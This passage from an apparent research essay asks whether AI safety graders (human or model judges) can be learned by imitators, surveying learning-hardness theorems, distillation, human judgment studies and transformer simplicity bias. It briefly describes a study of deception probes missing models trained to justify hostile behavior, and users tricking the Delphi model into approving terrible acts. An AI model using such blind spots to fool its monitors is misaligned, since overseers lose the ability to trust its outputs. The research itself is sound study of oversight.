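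The calculation needs very little depth because it mostly multiplies together a chosen subset of stored numbers, which threshold circuits can do in a constant number of layers. Raising the public number to a power becomes the same kind of multiplication if we compute its 1st, 2nd, 4th and 8th powers, and so on, in advance.

Therefore, no efficient algorithm can learn a class that contains these functions. Naor and Reingold contrast this with AC⁰, the class of constant-depth circuits that use only AND, OR and NOT. When all inputs are equally likely, a known algorithm learns these circuits in slightly more than polynomial time. Written guidelines that amount to a few nested conditions would fall into this easier class. A grader that weighs many considerations against each other may need threshold gates, so constant depth alone does not guarantee that it can be learned this efficiently.

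This argument has two gaps when applied to judge models. TC⁰ is an upper limit on what one-pass transformers can do, so they may not be able to compute everything in it. A large quantum computer could also break both of Naor and Reingold's constructions. Qian (2026), in *Information Loss Is All You Need*, claims a construction that would largely close both gaps. Its function takes a table of numbers, multiplies it by a secret list, rounds the results, and adds them up, keeping only the remainder after division by a prime. Qian argues that predicting the labels for random tables would be as hard as certain problems about high-dimensional grids, which researchers believe even quantum computers cannot solve efficiently.

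Qian also shows that a neural network with two hidden layers of ReLU units can compute these labels. If the proof is right, no efficient learner can learn all such networks from random examples, even when every label is correct. The obstacle would be purely computational, because the number of examples needed to determine the secret grows only in proportion to its length. Each block of a transformer contains a small network of a similar type, so a judge model's design does not seem to rule out hard functions. The proof is long and very new, and other researchers will need to check it. But Qian cites earlier work in which Chen, Gollakota and colleagues also found networks with two hidden layers hard to learn, for normally distributed inputs and under a related assumption.

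### If gradient descent found it once

A more promising argument is that judge models do not have arbitrary weights. Developers found those weights by gradient descent, so another run should be able to find them again, or at least find a function that behaves similarly.

This argument has some merit, because training doesn't favor getting closer to one random key over another, so it's hard to see how a judge would acquire a large pseudorandom function by accident. A developer who repeated the original training exactly, with the same starting weights, data and random choices, would also get the same judge. But an imitator usually sees only the finished judge's verdicts, which may contain less useful information than the judge received in training.

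Panigrahi, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Progressive distillation induces an implicit curriculum*, give a clear counterexample. They trained a teacher network with 50,000 hidden units on a parity of 6 secret features out of 100. It made no visible progress for a long time, then suddenly learned the parity after about 10 million steps. They then trained a student network with only 100 hidden units on the teacher's answers.

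In theory, a network of modest width that learns from raw data needs at least on the order of d^(k−1) examples to find k secret features among d. For 6 features out of 100, that is 10 billion examples, ignoring constant factors. The same lower bound applies to a student that learns only from a fully trained teacher, because the teacher's answers are by then just the correct labels and contain no hint about which features matter individually.

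The student can avoid this obstacle if it also learns from earlier versions of the teacher. During the teacher's sudden improvement, its answers were correlated with each of the six secret features, so a student could identify them one at a time. Panigrahi and colleagues tried versions from the beginning, middle and end of this period, and only the middle one allowed the student to reach 100% accuracy. The developer of an imitator rarely has access to half-trained versions of a model judge, and no such versions exist for a human grader.

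A student as large as the teacher, trained for as long, would presumably succeed in the same way the teacher did. The argument from gradient descent is therefore reasonable when the imitator has roughly the same resources as the judge, and it can break down when something is missing:

- **Pretraining.** An imitator that starts from scratch, rather than from a pretrained language model, has only the verdicts, and 100,000 safe-or-unsafe verdicts contain at most 100,000 bits, or about 12 kilobytes.
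- **Training labels.** Developers might train a judge on separate labels for threats, private data and dangerous instructions, but have it report only one overall verdict. If the judge flags anything with at least one of these problems, an imitator should be able to cope. If it combined 20 such labels by an odd-count rule, it could be easy to train with the labels and very hard to imitate without them.
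- **Hidden instructions.** A judge's verdicts depend on its prompt as well as its weights, and gradient descent did not find the prompt. A prompt could contain a random key and tell the judge to run a cipher. A normal prompt contains something more like a page of guidelines, which is far less of a problem, particularly if the imitator starts from a similar language model.

*Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021) finds that a student model trained to copy a teacher model often makes very different predictions from it, even when the student has enough capacity to match the teacher perfectly. In one experiment with images, adding artificially generated examples to the training data made the student match the teacher more closely but reduced its accuracy on the original task. A student can also become more accurate than its teacher by failing to copy it. That helps if we want a correct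 classifier, but if we want to imitate a grader, the student's improvements still count as disagreements with the grader.

### Could training produce hard functions?

*Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, 2026) claims that training models to justify their behavior may push them towards functions too complex for any efficient method to predict. If this were true of judge models, it would undermine the argument from their origins.

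Haralambiev trained models with 4 billion and 7 billion parameters to respond with hostility to questions about losing weight. Some of them learned to give a justification first. Probes, which are simple classifiers that check a model's internal activity for signs of deception, mostly caught the models that gave no justification but mostly missed those that did. This is evidence of a weakness in these particular probes.

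The experiment is not evidence that the models had learned a hard function. Haralambiev proves that no efficient probe can succeed if the trigger for the bad behavior is pseudorandom, but assumes the trigger is that complex and lists its actual complexity as an open question. In the experiment, the trigger was the topic of the question. The model that gave justifications was hostile in 94.9% of its answers to weight questions and in none of its answers to normal ones. On an equal mix of the two, guessing "hostile if and only if the question is about weight" would therefore be right about 97% of the time, whereas the best efficient guess about a pseudorandom trigger would be right about 50% of the time. The experiment also did not involve graders or imitators.

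### Typical networks

If we cannot say much about a judge's exact weights, we could ask whether networks with typical weights are learnable. The theorems on this seem to contradict each other.

Daniely and Vardi (2020), in *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks with Natural Weights*, studied networks with one hidden layer whose weights are drawn from a normal or another standard distribution. They found that no efficient algorithm can learn most of these networks under every input distribution, even when the number of hidden units grows only as the square of the logarithm of the number of input variables. Their proof assumes that it is hard to recognize that certain random logic puzzles have no solution.

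Therefore, no property shared by nearly all such networks can make them easy to learn. Suppose some property held for 90% of them, and an algorithm succeeded with probability 90% on any network that had it. The algorithm would then succeed on a randomly chosen network at least 81% of the time, which the theorem rules out.

But Daniely, Srebro and Vardi (2023) prove in *Most Neural Networks Are Almost Learnable* that, for any fixed number of layers, an efficient algorithm can learn most random networks to any fixed accuracy. Ordinary gradient descent on a ReLU network is enough, because on typical inputs a wide random network behaves much like a low-degree polynomial, which is easy to learn.

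The two results are compatible because they differ in whether the input source is chosen before or after the weights. In the 2020 theorem, an adversary sees the weights and then designs an input source that makes that network hard to learn. In the 2023 theorem, the input source is fixed before the random weights are drawn. The 2023 setting is closer to ordinary use of a judge model, since users don't normally study its weights to choose their questions.

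The 2020 theorem also differs from the familiar problem of training on one source and testing on another. In the theorem, the learner trains on examples from the adversary's own source and still fails, so collecting more verdicts from that source would not help. But the adversary deliberately builds the source around a logic puzzle, and the theorem gives no reason to think that anyone would produce such a source by accident.

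The positive result is much weaker in practice than it sounds. For a network with one hidden layer, a moderate activation function and an average error of 0.1 on outputs of typical size 1, the general bound on running time is the network's size raised to a power of around a million. Some common activation functions have much better bounds. The result also applies only when the number of layers stays fixed as the network grows. *On the Learnability of Deep Random Networks* (2019) proves that learnability falls exponentially with depth for random networks whose units give only yes-or-no outputs. Learnability also dropped sharply in its experiments with standard training methods.

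More importantly, a useful judge model, unlike a random network, has been trained to respond to the meaning of a text, and nobody has shown that it still behaves like a low-degree polynomial after training. The theorems show that a complicated-looking network can be easy to learn on one input source and hard on another, so we have to test a particular judge to find out which applies.

### Missing information

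Sometimes an imitator fails simply because it can't see what the grader sees. Suppose an AI assistant tells customers their account balances, and the grader marks an answer safe if it matches the bank's records. The rule is simple, but an imitator that sees only the answer can't tell whether "$412" is correct. If 90% of answers are correct and nothing in their wording distinguishes them from the rest, the best the imitator can do is approve everything and be wrong 10% of the time.

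In general, if the grader flags a share p of the cases that look the same to an imitator, the imitator must be wrong on at least p or 1 − p of those cases, whichever is smaller. Unlike the hardness of pseudorandom functions, this limit does not depend on computing power. With unlimited time, an imitator could find a pseudorandom function's key by trying every possibility, but it could not work out a bank balance it has never seen. The developer can remove this limit simply by giving the imitator the relevant record.

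Missing information is also easy to overlook because it doesn't make the grader inconsistent. The bank's grader gives the same verdict if it grades the same answer twice, so a noise ceiling estimated from repeated verdicts would be 100%, although no imitator without the records can exceed 90%. A developer who saw an imitator stuck at 90% might wrongly conclude that the grader was too complex to learn, or that the imitator needed more data.

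How much an imitator can learn depends on whether the hidden information changes from case to case. If a grader runs every solution to one programming problem against the same hidden tests, an imitator can gradually learn from the verdicts what those tests check. Much less of this knowledge carries over if every problem comes with new tests. A private list of banned accounts is somewhere in between. The imitator can memorize the accounts it has seen, but if the list follows no pattern, it can only guess about new ones. The no-free-lunch theorem describes this situation, which an ordinary database produces here without cryptography.

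An imitator of a grader that runs code may lack both information and computing power. Suppose the tests are public, but the only way to find out whether a program passes is to run it for an hour. A one-pass imitator has all the information but will still often be wrong, because it cannot do that much computation. Seeing more of the grader's verdicts may help it recognize common mistakes, but the simplest solution is to let it run the program too.

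## How simple is human judgment when it is measured?

Since the 1950s, psychologists have measured how predictable people's judgments are. They ask someone to judge many similar cases, then check how well a simple equation reproduces the answers.

### The lens model

Most of this research uses the lens model, which grew out of the psychologist Egon Brunswik's work. In this model, a judge uses several pieces of information about a case, called cues, to estimate something that the cues predict imperfectly. Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann (2013), in *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*, list a typical study in which 20 teachers used five cues to predict the end-of-year reading scores of 118 kindergarten children.

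Researchers then fit two weighted sums of the cues, one to the outcomes and one to the judge's estimates. This gives four quantities:

- Rₑ is the correlation between the outcomes and their weighted sum, which measures how predictable the outcomes are.
- Rₛ is the correlation between the judge's estimates and their weighted sum. Researchers call it consistency.
- G is the correlation between the two weighted sums, so it is high if the judge gives each cue about the weight it deserves.
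- C is the correlation between the parts of the outcomes and of the estimates that the weighted sums fail to explain.

The judge's accuracy rₐ, the correlation between estimates and outcomes, is then

rₐ = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √((1 − Rₑ²)(1 − Rₛ²)).

For a safety grader, the outcome would be whether an answer is harmful. G, Rₑ and C all depend on that outcome. Only Rₛ measures how well a simple rule predicts the grader's judgments, whether or not those judgments are correct.

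*Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) combined 78 papers covering 259 tasks and almost 320,000 individual judgments. The average Rₛ was 0.80, so a weighted sum of the cues accounts for roughly 0.80² = 64% of the variance in a typical judge's estimates. G averaged 0.81, Rₑ 0.79 and C 0.05. Putting these averages into the equation gives an accuracy of 0.53, of which the term containing C contributes only 0.02. The studies observed a similar accuracy, 0.55.

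The best-known finding is that a weighted sum fitted to a judge's estimates predicts outcomes better, on average, than the judge does. The sums correlated 0.64 with the outcomes on average, compared with 0.55 for the judges themselves. The sum applies the judge's own weights every time, without the judge's lapses. This result suggests that a simple rule contains most of what is useful in people's estimates, although Karelaia and Hogarth note that a proper test would use fresh cases. It doesn't show that the rule closely imitates the judge, because the two disagree whenever the rule is right and the judge is wrong.

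Later work gives fairly similar numbers. The published version, *Determinants of linear judgment* (2008), covers a slightly different set of 249 tasks from 86 papers. For tasks where judges had no chance to learn, it gives an average Rₛ of 0.80, against 0.77 in the 2007 draft. Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, also left out studies with feedback or training. They found the equations beat the judges in 42 of 52 tasks, by an average of 0.07 rather than 0.09. The advantage was 0.12 over novices but only 0.03 over experts, and it disappeared in medicine. Correcting for measurement error and similar problems raised the overall estimate to 0.23. That estimate is based on a smaller set of tasks, however, and Kaufmann and Wittmann warn against comparing the two figures directly.

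### What the equation misses

A consistency of 0.80 leaves 36% of the variance unexplained. Some of this is noise, and some is structure that a weighted sum can't express. Rₛ doesn't separate the two, so "consistency" is a slightly misleading name for it.

The warning-sign version of the toy grader always gives the same verdict on the same output, yet its Rₛ is only 0.84, because a weighted sum of the five signs explains just 70% of the variance in a yes-or-no verdict. An imitator that rounded the sum to yes or no would still match every verdict. The odd-count version is equally repeatable, but its Rₛ is zero. An average Rₛ of 0.80 is therefore good evidence that people doing these tasks do not behave much like the odd-count version, though a lower average would not have been evidence that they do.

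We can estimate how much of the 36% is noise from how closely judges' repeated judgments agree. Kaufmann and colleagues cite an average correlation of 0.78 between professionals' first and second judgments of the same cases. If the noise is independent each time, about 78% of the variance is repeatable and 22% is noise. The remaining 14% (78% minus 64%) is structure that the weighted sum misses. This estimate is rough because the 0.78 comes from other judges and tasks. With the consistency of 0.77 that Kaufmann and colleagues found in tasks without feedback, the missed structure would be 19%.

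Some of the consistency figures may also be too high, because a weighted sum of many cues can fit a small number of judgments by chance. In one study in the meta-analysis by Kaufmann and colleagues, 18 psychologists and case managers predicted which of 33 inmates would become violent, and the researchers list 17 cues. If a judge had answered at random, a regression on all 17 cues would on average explain 17/32 = 53% of the variance, which corresponds to an Rₛ of about 0.73. Researchers can avoid this by using fewer cues or testing the equation on new judgments. The problem is much smaller in a typical laboratory task with three cues and nearly a hundred judgments, where random answers would give about 3%.

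The low average for C is weaker evidence than it may seem, because C detects missed structure only when that structure also helps predict the outcome. If a grader applied an odd-count rule to details unrelated to actual harm, C would stay at zero. Karelaia and Hogarth also set C to zero wherever a paper did not report it.

A bigger problem for applying these results to safety grading is that most of the tasks were very simple. In 159 of them, judges had only two or three cues, and in most the experimenter supplied the values. C was 0.03 when the experimenter supplied the values but 0.13 when judges had to find or infer the cues themselves, and it reached 0.17 among experts. Karelaia and Hogarth think these judges were using information that the researchers had left out of their equations. Someone reading a chatbot's answer also has to work out which features matter, so a weighted sum of a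 few features chosen in advance would probably miss more of that person's verdicts. But a language model that reads the whole answer isn't restricted to those features.

Judges were about equally predictable however many cues they had, with Rₛ about 0.8 for two cues, three, or more. However, G fell from 0.88 with two or three cues to 0.71 with more. People seem to weigh the evidence less well in complicated cases, but their estimates remain about as close to a weighted sum. For a safety grader, this would mean that difficult answers lead to more errors of judgment without making the grader harder to imitate.

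Even where a weighted sum fits people's judgments, it may not describe how they make them. Scholten, Schumacher and Kelber (2026), in *Brunswik's fundamental principle explained*, argue that weighted-sum equations do not describe how people adjust their use of cues with experience. They propose a model in which a person gathers evidence from the available cues until the evidence reaches a threshold, and they fit this model to response times as well as choices.

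The process behind a verdict matters even to an imitator that only needs to predict the verdict, because different processes can agree on ordinary cases and disagree on others. Suppose one person flags any answer that contains dangerous instructions, and another flags any answer with at least two of three problems: dangerous instructions, insults and private data. If the three problems nearly always occur together, the two people give the same verdicts on ordinary answers, and an imitator can't learn which rule to copy from any number of those examples. But the two people disagree about an answer that contains dangerous instructions and no insults or private data. Overlap of this kind is common outside the laboratory. The cues were correlated in every field study that Karelaia and Hogarth could classify on this point.

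### Completeness

Economists have a measure that deals with noise more directly. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Completeness of Economic Models*, define a model's completeness as the share of the predictable variation that it captures:

completeness = (naive error − model's error) / (naive error − lowest possible error).

The naive error is the error of a simple baseline, such as always guessing the average. Suppose a grader flags half of all answers and records the wrong verdict 10% of the time. Always guessing "safe" gives an error of 50%, and no imitator can get below 10%. An imitator that gets 18% of the recorded verdicts wrong still has a completeness of (50 − 18)/(50 − 10) = 80%. If we measure error by unexplained variance, the lens model's weighted sums have a completeness of (100 − 36)/(100 − 22) = 82%, based on the estimates above.

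When a dataset contains many responses to each question, researchers can estimate the lowest possible error with a table that lists the average response to every question. Fudenberg and colleagues did this with data from people who stated the guaranteed amount of money they considered as good as a given gamble. Cumulative prospect theory, a formula in which people give too much weight to small probabilities, was about 95% complete, meaning that a handful of parameters captured nearly everything that could be predicted.

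Three of the same economists had earlier found a very different result in *The Theory is Predictive, but is it Complete?* (Kleinberg, Liang and Mullainathan, 2017), which studied people trying to write down sequences that looked like random coin flips. The best existing psychological models captured only about 15% of the predictable variation. The benchmark was a table that predicts the eighth flip from the first seven. It needs only 2⁷ = 128 entries, so the variation the models missed was not hard to learn. Low completeness can simply mean that researchers have not written down the right formula, and a learner that doesn't depend on their formula may still succeed.

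Safety datasets rarely allow this calculation, because they seldom contain many verdicts on the same answer.

### General models of human choice

Most of the studies so far fit a separate equation to each task. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz and colleagues, 2025) instead tried to predict behavior in many tasks with a single model, Centaur. Centaur is a language model with 70 billion parameters, fine-tuned on transcripts of 160 psychology experiments in which more than 60,000 people made over 10 million choices. In almost every experiment, it predicted the choices of people who were not in its training data better than specialized psychological models did. It also predicted choices well in some experiments with altered instructions or a different structure.

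This supports the view that a large pretrained network can learn the regularities in human choices without anyone specifying the relevant cues. It is weaker evidence that those regularities are simple, because a model of this size could also learn complicated ones.

Critics question whether Centaur has learned how people think. In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, Bowers and colleagues (2025) tested its memory for digits. People can usually repeat about seven, but Centaur repeated up to 256. Liu and Ding (2025) found that on some tasks Centaur still predicted people's choices fairly well after they removed the task description or replaced it with misleading instructions. Centaur may therefore rely partly on patterns in the sequence of choices, such as a tendency to repeat the previous one.

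Binz and colleagues tested how well Centaur predicts choices in experiments broadly like those it was trained on, while Bowers and colleagues tested it on problems where a human limit should have kept it from succeeding. A model trained to imitate a safety grader could also fail to reproduce human limits. For example, people miss a flaw hidden in the middle of a very long answer, but an imitator trained on short answers would be unlikely to reproduce that mistake.

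### Moral and safety verdicts

Unlike most laboratory judgments, safety verdicts often have no outcome to check them against. People also disagree about them, as the chatbot ratings collected by Aroyo and colleagues showed, and they disagree more about some types of verdict than others. In *BeaverTails*, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) report that crowdworkers agreed about 82% of the time on whether an answer was safe, but only about 61% of the time on which of two answers was less harmful. If the noise is even, those figures imply that the noise ceiling for a single worker is about 90% on the first task and 73% on the second.

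Disagreement between people does not by itself make a grader hard to learn. If one worker is always strict about medical advice and another never is, each may be easy to imitate separately. But a model that isn't told who gave which verdict has to treat the workers' disagreement as noise.

Models can predict moral judgments well when most people agree. *Can AI language models replace human participants?* (Dillion et al., 2023) compared GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios with people's average ratings and found a correlation of 0.95. But averaging over many people removes most of the noise, so the correlation with any one person's ratings would have been lower. Published scenarios may also have been in the model's training data.

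*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced ETHICS, the best-known benchmark of learned moral judgment. One part of it contains short descriptions of actions that people marked as clearly wrong or not, leaving out cases on which they disagreed. The researchers also made a harder test set by adversarial filtering, which removes items that other trained models classify easily. The language model RoBERTa-large got about 90% of this part's ordinary test items right but only about 63% of the harder ones, where guessing would get about half right.

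The filtering partly guarantees this drop, because removing the items that similar models get right lowers the next model's score on what is left. The drop therefore does not by itself show that human morality has a hard core that models cannot learn. The labels on the remaining items still come from people who found the cases clear, and much larger models have appeared since 2021. The result does show that an imitator can be accurate on ordinary items but do little better than chance on a particular group of inputs, and that researchers can find these inputs using only another trained model.

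Delphi, a model that answers moral questions in everyday language, had similar difficulties outside its test set. Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, trained it on 1.7 million examples of people's moral judgments, and human raters agreed with about 92% of its answers to test questions. When the researchers put it online, users soon found that adding a phrase such as "if it makes everyone happy" could make it approve of terrible acts. Almost no one would change their verdict because of that phrase. The correct verdicts here were about as simple as verdicts can be, so the errors came from what Delphi had learned rather than from the complexity of human judgment.

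### Limits of comprehension and attention

Some people argue that human values must be learnable because people can only value what they can comprehend. In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth (2020) gives a version of this premise, that people value things in their own mental picture of the world, such as friends and trees, rather than the exact positions of atoms. A property that nobody can notice or imagine cannot affect anyone's verdict. On this argument, a learner with the same concepts as people only needs to find how the verdict depends on those concepts.

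A standard objection is that the dependence could still be very complicated. *Complex Value Systems are Required to Realize Valuable Futures* (Yudkowsky, 2011) argues that human values have no short description and that leaving out even one part could have terrible results. But a long rule may still be learnable from a practical number of verdicts if the learner can find it. Comprehension doesn't guarantee that the learner can, since people recognize sarcasm instantly even though nobody can write down how they do it.

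The argument becomes more precise if we assume limited attention. Suppose a grader's verdict depends on only 5 of 20 known features, but can depend on them in any way, including by an odd-count rule. There are 15,504 ways to choose the five features and 2³² possible rules for each choice. By the formula given earlier for short rules, about 700 noiseless verdicts are enough for 95% accuracy with 95% confidence, and a computer can easily try every choice of features. With 1,000 features to choose from, only about 1,100 verdicts are needed, but there are 8 trillion choices to try.

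The argument weakens quickly as the grader uses more features. If the verdict depends on 10 of the 1,000 features, about 15,000 verdicts still suffice, but there are more than 10²³ possible sets of 10 features, too many to check one by one. A learner can then succeed only if the rule makes the relevant features easier to find, as the warning-sign rule does and the odd-count rule does not. So a limit of five features would make a grader learnable whatever its rule, but a limit of ten would not.

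Karelaia and Hogarth point out that people may use different combinations of cues on different cases, which a single set of weights cannot capture. A grader who asks at most five yes-or-no questions about each answer, choosing each question based on the previous replies, could use up to 31 different questions overall. This doesn't change the conclusion much, because Ehrenfeucht and Haussler (1989), in *Learning Decision Trees from Random Examples*, proved that an algorithm can learn such question trees in polynomial time if the number of questions per case is fixed.

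Karelaia and Hogarth mention several studies in which experts used surprisingly little information. But the features in those studies were test scores and financial ratios, which a computer can read directly. In safety grading, a single feature might be "this would help someone build a weapon", and judging that can take a lot of knowledge. Using few features simplifies only the final step, where the grader combines them into a verdict. An imitator still has to get the features themselves from its pretraining or learn them from the verdicts.

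### Predicting verdicts and inferring values

Imitating someone's verdicts perfectly would not necessarily reveal what that person wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that observing a person's behavior is not enough to separate their preferences from their mistakes, even if we favor simple explanations.

They describe a person as a pair consisting of a reward, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns any reward into behavior. The planner includes all the person's biases and errors. Suppose we know exactly how a grader would respond to every possible answer, including that the grader approves of answers with broken web links. Several pairs explain this behavior equally well:

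- The grader wants to avoid harm and give people useful answers, but doesn't check the links.
- The grader is perfectly rational and wants exactly the verdicts given, broken links included.
- The grader is perfectly anti-rational, always choosing the worst option, and wants the opposite of those verdicts.
- The grader wants nothing, and gives the verdicts by habit.

Most of us would choose the explanation that the grader doesn't check the links, but it isn't the shortest. Each of the other three requires only a description of the grader's behavior and a few extra words. Armstrong and Mindermann show that the length of these degenerate explanations is always within a small constant of the shortest possible. A reasonable explanation has to describe real preferences and biases separately, so it will probably be longer. Selecting for short descriptions therefore gives a learner no basis for choosing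 it, even with unlimited data and computing time.

Predicting verdicts avoids this problem because all four explanations predict the same verdicts. Imitating the grader doesn't require knowing which explanation is true, and a bias toward simple functions can help the imitator find the behavior they share. The distinction between preferences and mistakes matters again if a developer wants the imitator to correct the grader, for instance by marking down answers whose links the grader never checked. The grader's verdicts alone cannot show whether that would be a correction or a new error, so the developer has to assume which verdicts are mistakes.

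## Do neural networks favor functions as simple as human verdicts?

A learner needs few verdicts to learn a short rule if it can find that rule among an enormous number of candidates. Many researchers think neural networks can do this because they are biased toward simple functions, so an ordinary reward model might be able to imitate any grader whose rule is simple. But simplicity can be measured in several ways, and the argument works only if the grader's rule is simple in the sense that the network favors.

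### Description length and sensitivity

The most general measure is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. For a grader, the output is the list of its verdicts on every possible input. The toy grader's list has 1,048,576 entries, but a few lines of code would print it for either version. No algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, so researchers use substitutes such as the size of the list after compression. *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) points out that description length is hard to measure for the functions neural networks compute, and measures their degree of nonlinearity instead.

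The other common measure is sensitivity, which is the number of features that would each reverse a grader's verdict on an input if we changed that feature alone. If an output has exactly three of the five warning signs, removing any one of them reverses the warning-sign verdict, and changing any of the other 17 features has no effect, so the sensitivity is 3. The odd-count verdict on the same output reverses if we change any one of the ten secret features, so its sensitivity is 10.

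The odd-count version has a sensitivity of 10 on every output. The warning-sign version has an average sensitivity of about 1.9, which is the 20 features multiplied by the 9.4% chance of a reversal reported earlier.

*Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues, 2022) notes that functions with low sensitivity also have low Kolmogorov complexity, but that the reverse is not always true. In the toy grader, for example, it takes about 14 bits to specify which 5 of the 20 features are warning signs and about 17.5 bits to specify which 10 are secret, once we know the form of the rule. The descriptions are almost equally short, but the secret-feature version is more than five times as sensitive. A bias toward short descriptions would therefore help a network with both versions, whereas a bias toward low sensitivity would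 help only with the warning-sign version.

### Experiments on small Boolean functions

In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025), Mingard, Rees and colleagues tested the bias on functions of seven yes/no features, which have only 128 possible inputs. They trained networks until they fit 64 of the inputs perfectly, then tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit any set of 64 training labels, and picking one at random does no better than chance on the test inputs. The networks were large enough to represent every function of seven features, so their size did not limit them to simple ones.

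The researchers also varied the strength of the bias. In networks with tanh units, drawing the starting weights from a wider distribution weakens the bias. They trained each kind of network from 1,000 random starting points, and measured a function's complexity by how well a standard compression method (Lempel–Ziv) could shorten its list of 128 labels. The strongly biased networks made far fewer errors than the weakly biased ones on simple targets, but both performed poorly on very complex targets.

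A fairly small weakening of the bias toward simple functions matters because complex functions are so numerous. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2ᴷ. In the strongly biased networks, the probability that random weights produce one particular function falls roughly as 2⁻ᴷ. The two effects cancel, so simple and complex functions are about equally likely overall. If the probability fell only as 2^(−0.8K), functions of complexity 100 would together be 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as likely as functions of complexity 50. The weakly biased networks still favored the simplest functions over the average function by a factor of about 10²⁵, but this did not offset the number of complex functions.

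The strongly biased networks most often learned a function simpler than the target. If reward models behave the same way, they should leave out some of the grader's exceptions more often than they invent new ones.

These probabilities describe networks with random weights, but developers use trained ones. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) tested whether this matters much. They trained between 10,000 and a million networks per experiment and counted how often training produced each function. The counts correlated closely with estimates of how often random weights that fit the training data would give the same function. This held for several image datasets and a set of film reviews, so the bias seems to come mainly from the network's design rather than from gradient descent.

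The 2025 study found a similar pattern with images of handwritten digits, but the advantage of the strongly biased networks shrank when the researchers corrupted 25% or 50% of the training labels. Human verdicts contain errors too, but this result may apply less to reward models. The networks in the study trained until they had memorized every label, including the wrong ones. Developers often train a reward model for only about one pass through the data, which gives it less opportunity to memorize wrong labels.

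Mingard, Rees and colleagues also limit their claim to why large networks generalize at all. They treat how to make a working network more accurate as a separate question, and a developer who wants to reduce a disagreement rate from 10% to 5% needs an answer to that question.

### Real datasets and language models

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, argue that the counting theorem has little practical relevance because real datasets are much simpler than random ones. They measured how simple the labels in real datasets are by compressing them with trained networks. If a network assigns high probability to the correct labels, we can store the network and a short list of corrections instead of the labels. This method compressed the labels substantially for most of the tabular datasets they tried and for two standard image datasets.

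They then turned tables of data on, for example, online ad clicks and airline delays into images, with one pixel per column, and trained image-recognition networks on them. The networks still predicted the labels well, although nothing about the data suited their design. A general preference for simple functions accounted for most of their success.

The same approach would work for human verdicts, but poor compression would reflect noise as much as complexity. Suppose someone chooses between 100,000 pairs of answers, picking the first about half the time, and the noise ceiling is 80%. Storing the choices directly takes 100,000 bits. Using an imitator that reaches the ceiling, it takes about 72,200 bits, plus the bits needed to describe the imitator. The choices can therefore shrink by at most 28%, however simple the person's settled opinions are.

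Goldblum and colleagues also tested language models. They generated number sequences from short arithmetic formulas, such as 0, 3, 8, 15 from (2 + i) × i, and measured the probability GPT-3 assigned to them. The probability fell exponentially as the formulas got longer, and larger versions of GPT-3 favored simple sequences more strongly. An untrained GPT-2 with random weights also produced simple, repetitive sequences far more often than complex ones, and pretraining strengthened this preference. GPT-3's preference may therefore not come entirely from its training data.

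This is good evidence that language models have a simplicity bias before they see any text. It is weaker evidence about reward models, because continuing a number sequence is very different from judging whether an answer is harmful. Goldblum and colleagues' argument is also about problems that a learner cannot generalize on, which they distinguish from unusual or adversarial inputs on which an otherwise successful model fails.

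### Transformers and low sensitivity

Most reward models are transformers, and several studies have found that transformers favor functions with low sensitivity, meaning that changing one input feature rarely reverses the output. Bhattamishra and colleagues compared transformers with LSTMs, an older type of network that reads its input one item at a time. A function chosen at random reverses its output about half the time when one feature changes. Transformers with random weights mostly computed functions that reversed their output far less often than that, and less often than the functions LSTMs computed.

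The difference remained after training. Bhattamishra and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs on 1,000 strings of 40 features with random labels. Both learned to fit the labels, moving from functions of low sensitivity to more sensitive ones, but the transformers ended with much lower sensitivity. When the labels followed a rule that depended on only a few features and 10% of them were wrong, the transformers still generalized almost perfectly, whereas the LSTMs memorized the errors. This is encouraging for imitating human graders, who also make mistakes.

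*Trapped by simplicity* (Peters, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested the same function as the warning-sign version of the toy grader, a majority vote of 5 features out of 20. Transformers learned it reliably from 2,000 examples. The paper also tested an odd-count rule on 4 features out of 20. Some transformers learned that rule, but a large fraction of training runs failed.

Real answers consist of words rather than yes/no features. Vasudeva, Fu and colleagues (2025) extended the measure in *Transformers Learn Low Sensitivity Functions*. They added a little random noise to one part of the input at a time, such as an image patch or the numbers that represent a word, and counted how often the prediction changed. Transformers had lower sensitivity than the other types of network in both image and language tasks.

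It is less clear that safety verdicts have low sensitivity. Changing one word in a long answer usually wouldn't affect the verdict, so average sensitivity is probably low. But removing "not" from "do not mix bleach with ammonia" turns a warning into dangerous advice. That one word would barely affect the average, even though a safety grader has to catch its removal.

Theorists have started to explain where the bias comes from. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (2024) proves that a transformer that fits a highly sensitive function must be in a very steep minimum, where tiny changes to its weights greatly increase its error. Kövér, Butoi and colleagues prove in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) that, for long enough inputs, a transformer with random weights almost certainly has some inputs with zero sensitivity.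 The odd-count version has no such inputs, so random weights will almost never compute it on long inputs. The theorem does not rule out majority votes, because they have many inputs with zero sensitivity.

The theorem applies only when inputs are long enough. It also covers a grader that looks only at the first feature, yet Kövér and colleagues found that transformers easily learn this rule at moderate lengths. For a transformer with 32 layers and a width of 4,096, the formula gives at least about N⁵⁹ inputs with zero sensitivity, where N is the number of features. Below about 535 features, this is more than the number of possible inputs, so the theorem can't apply.

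Transformers can also learn some sensitive functions with suitable training. *Learning Moderately Input-Sensitive Functions* (2025) trains them to decode QR codes and cites earlier successes in arithmetic and symbolic mathematics, including a transformer that solved integrals more accurately than standard commercial software. A sensitive grader may therefore still be learnable, though learning it may take more verdicts or more careful training.

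### The matching argument

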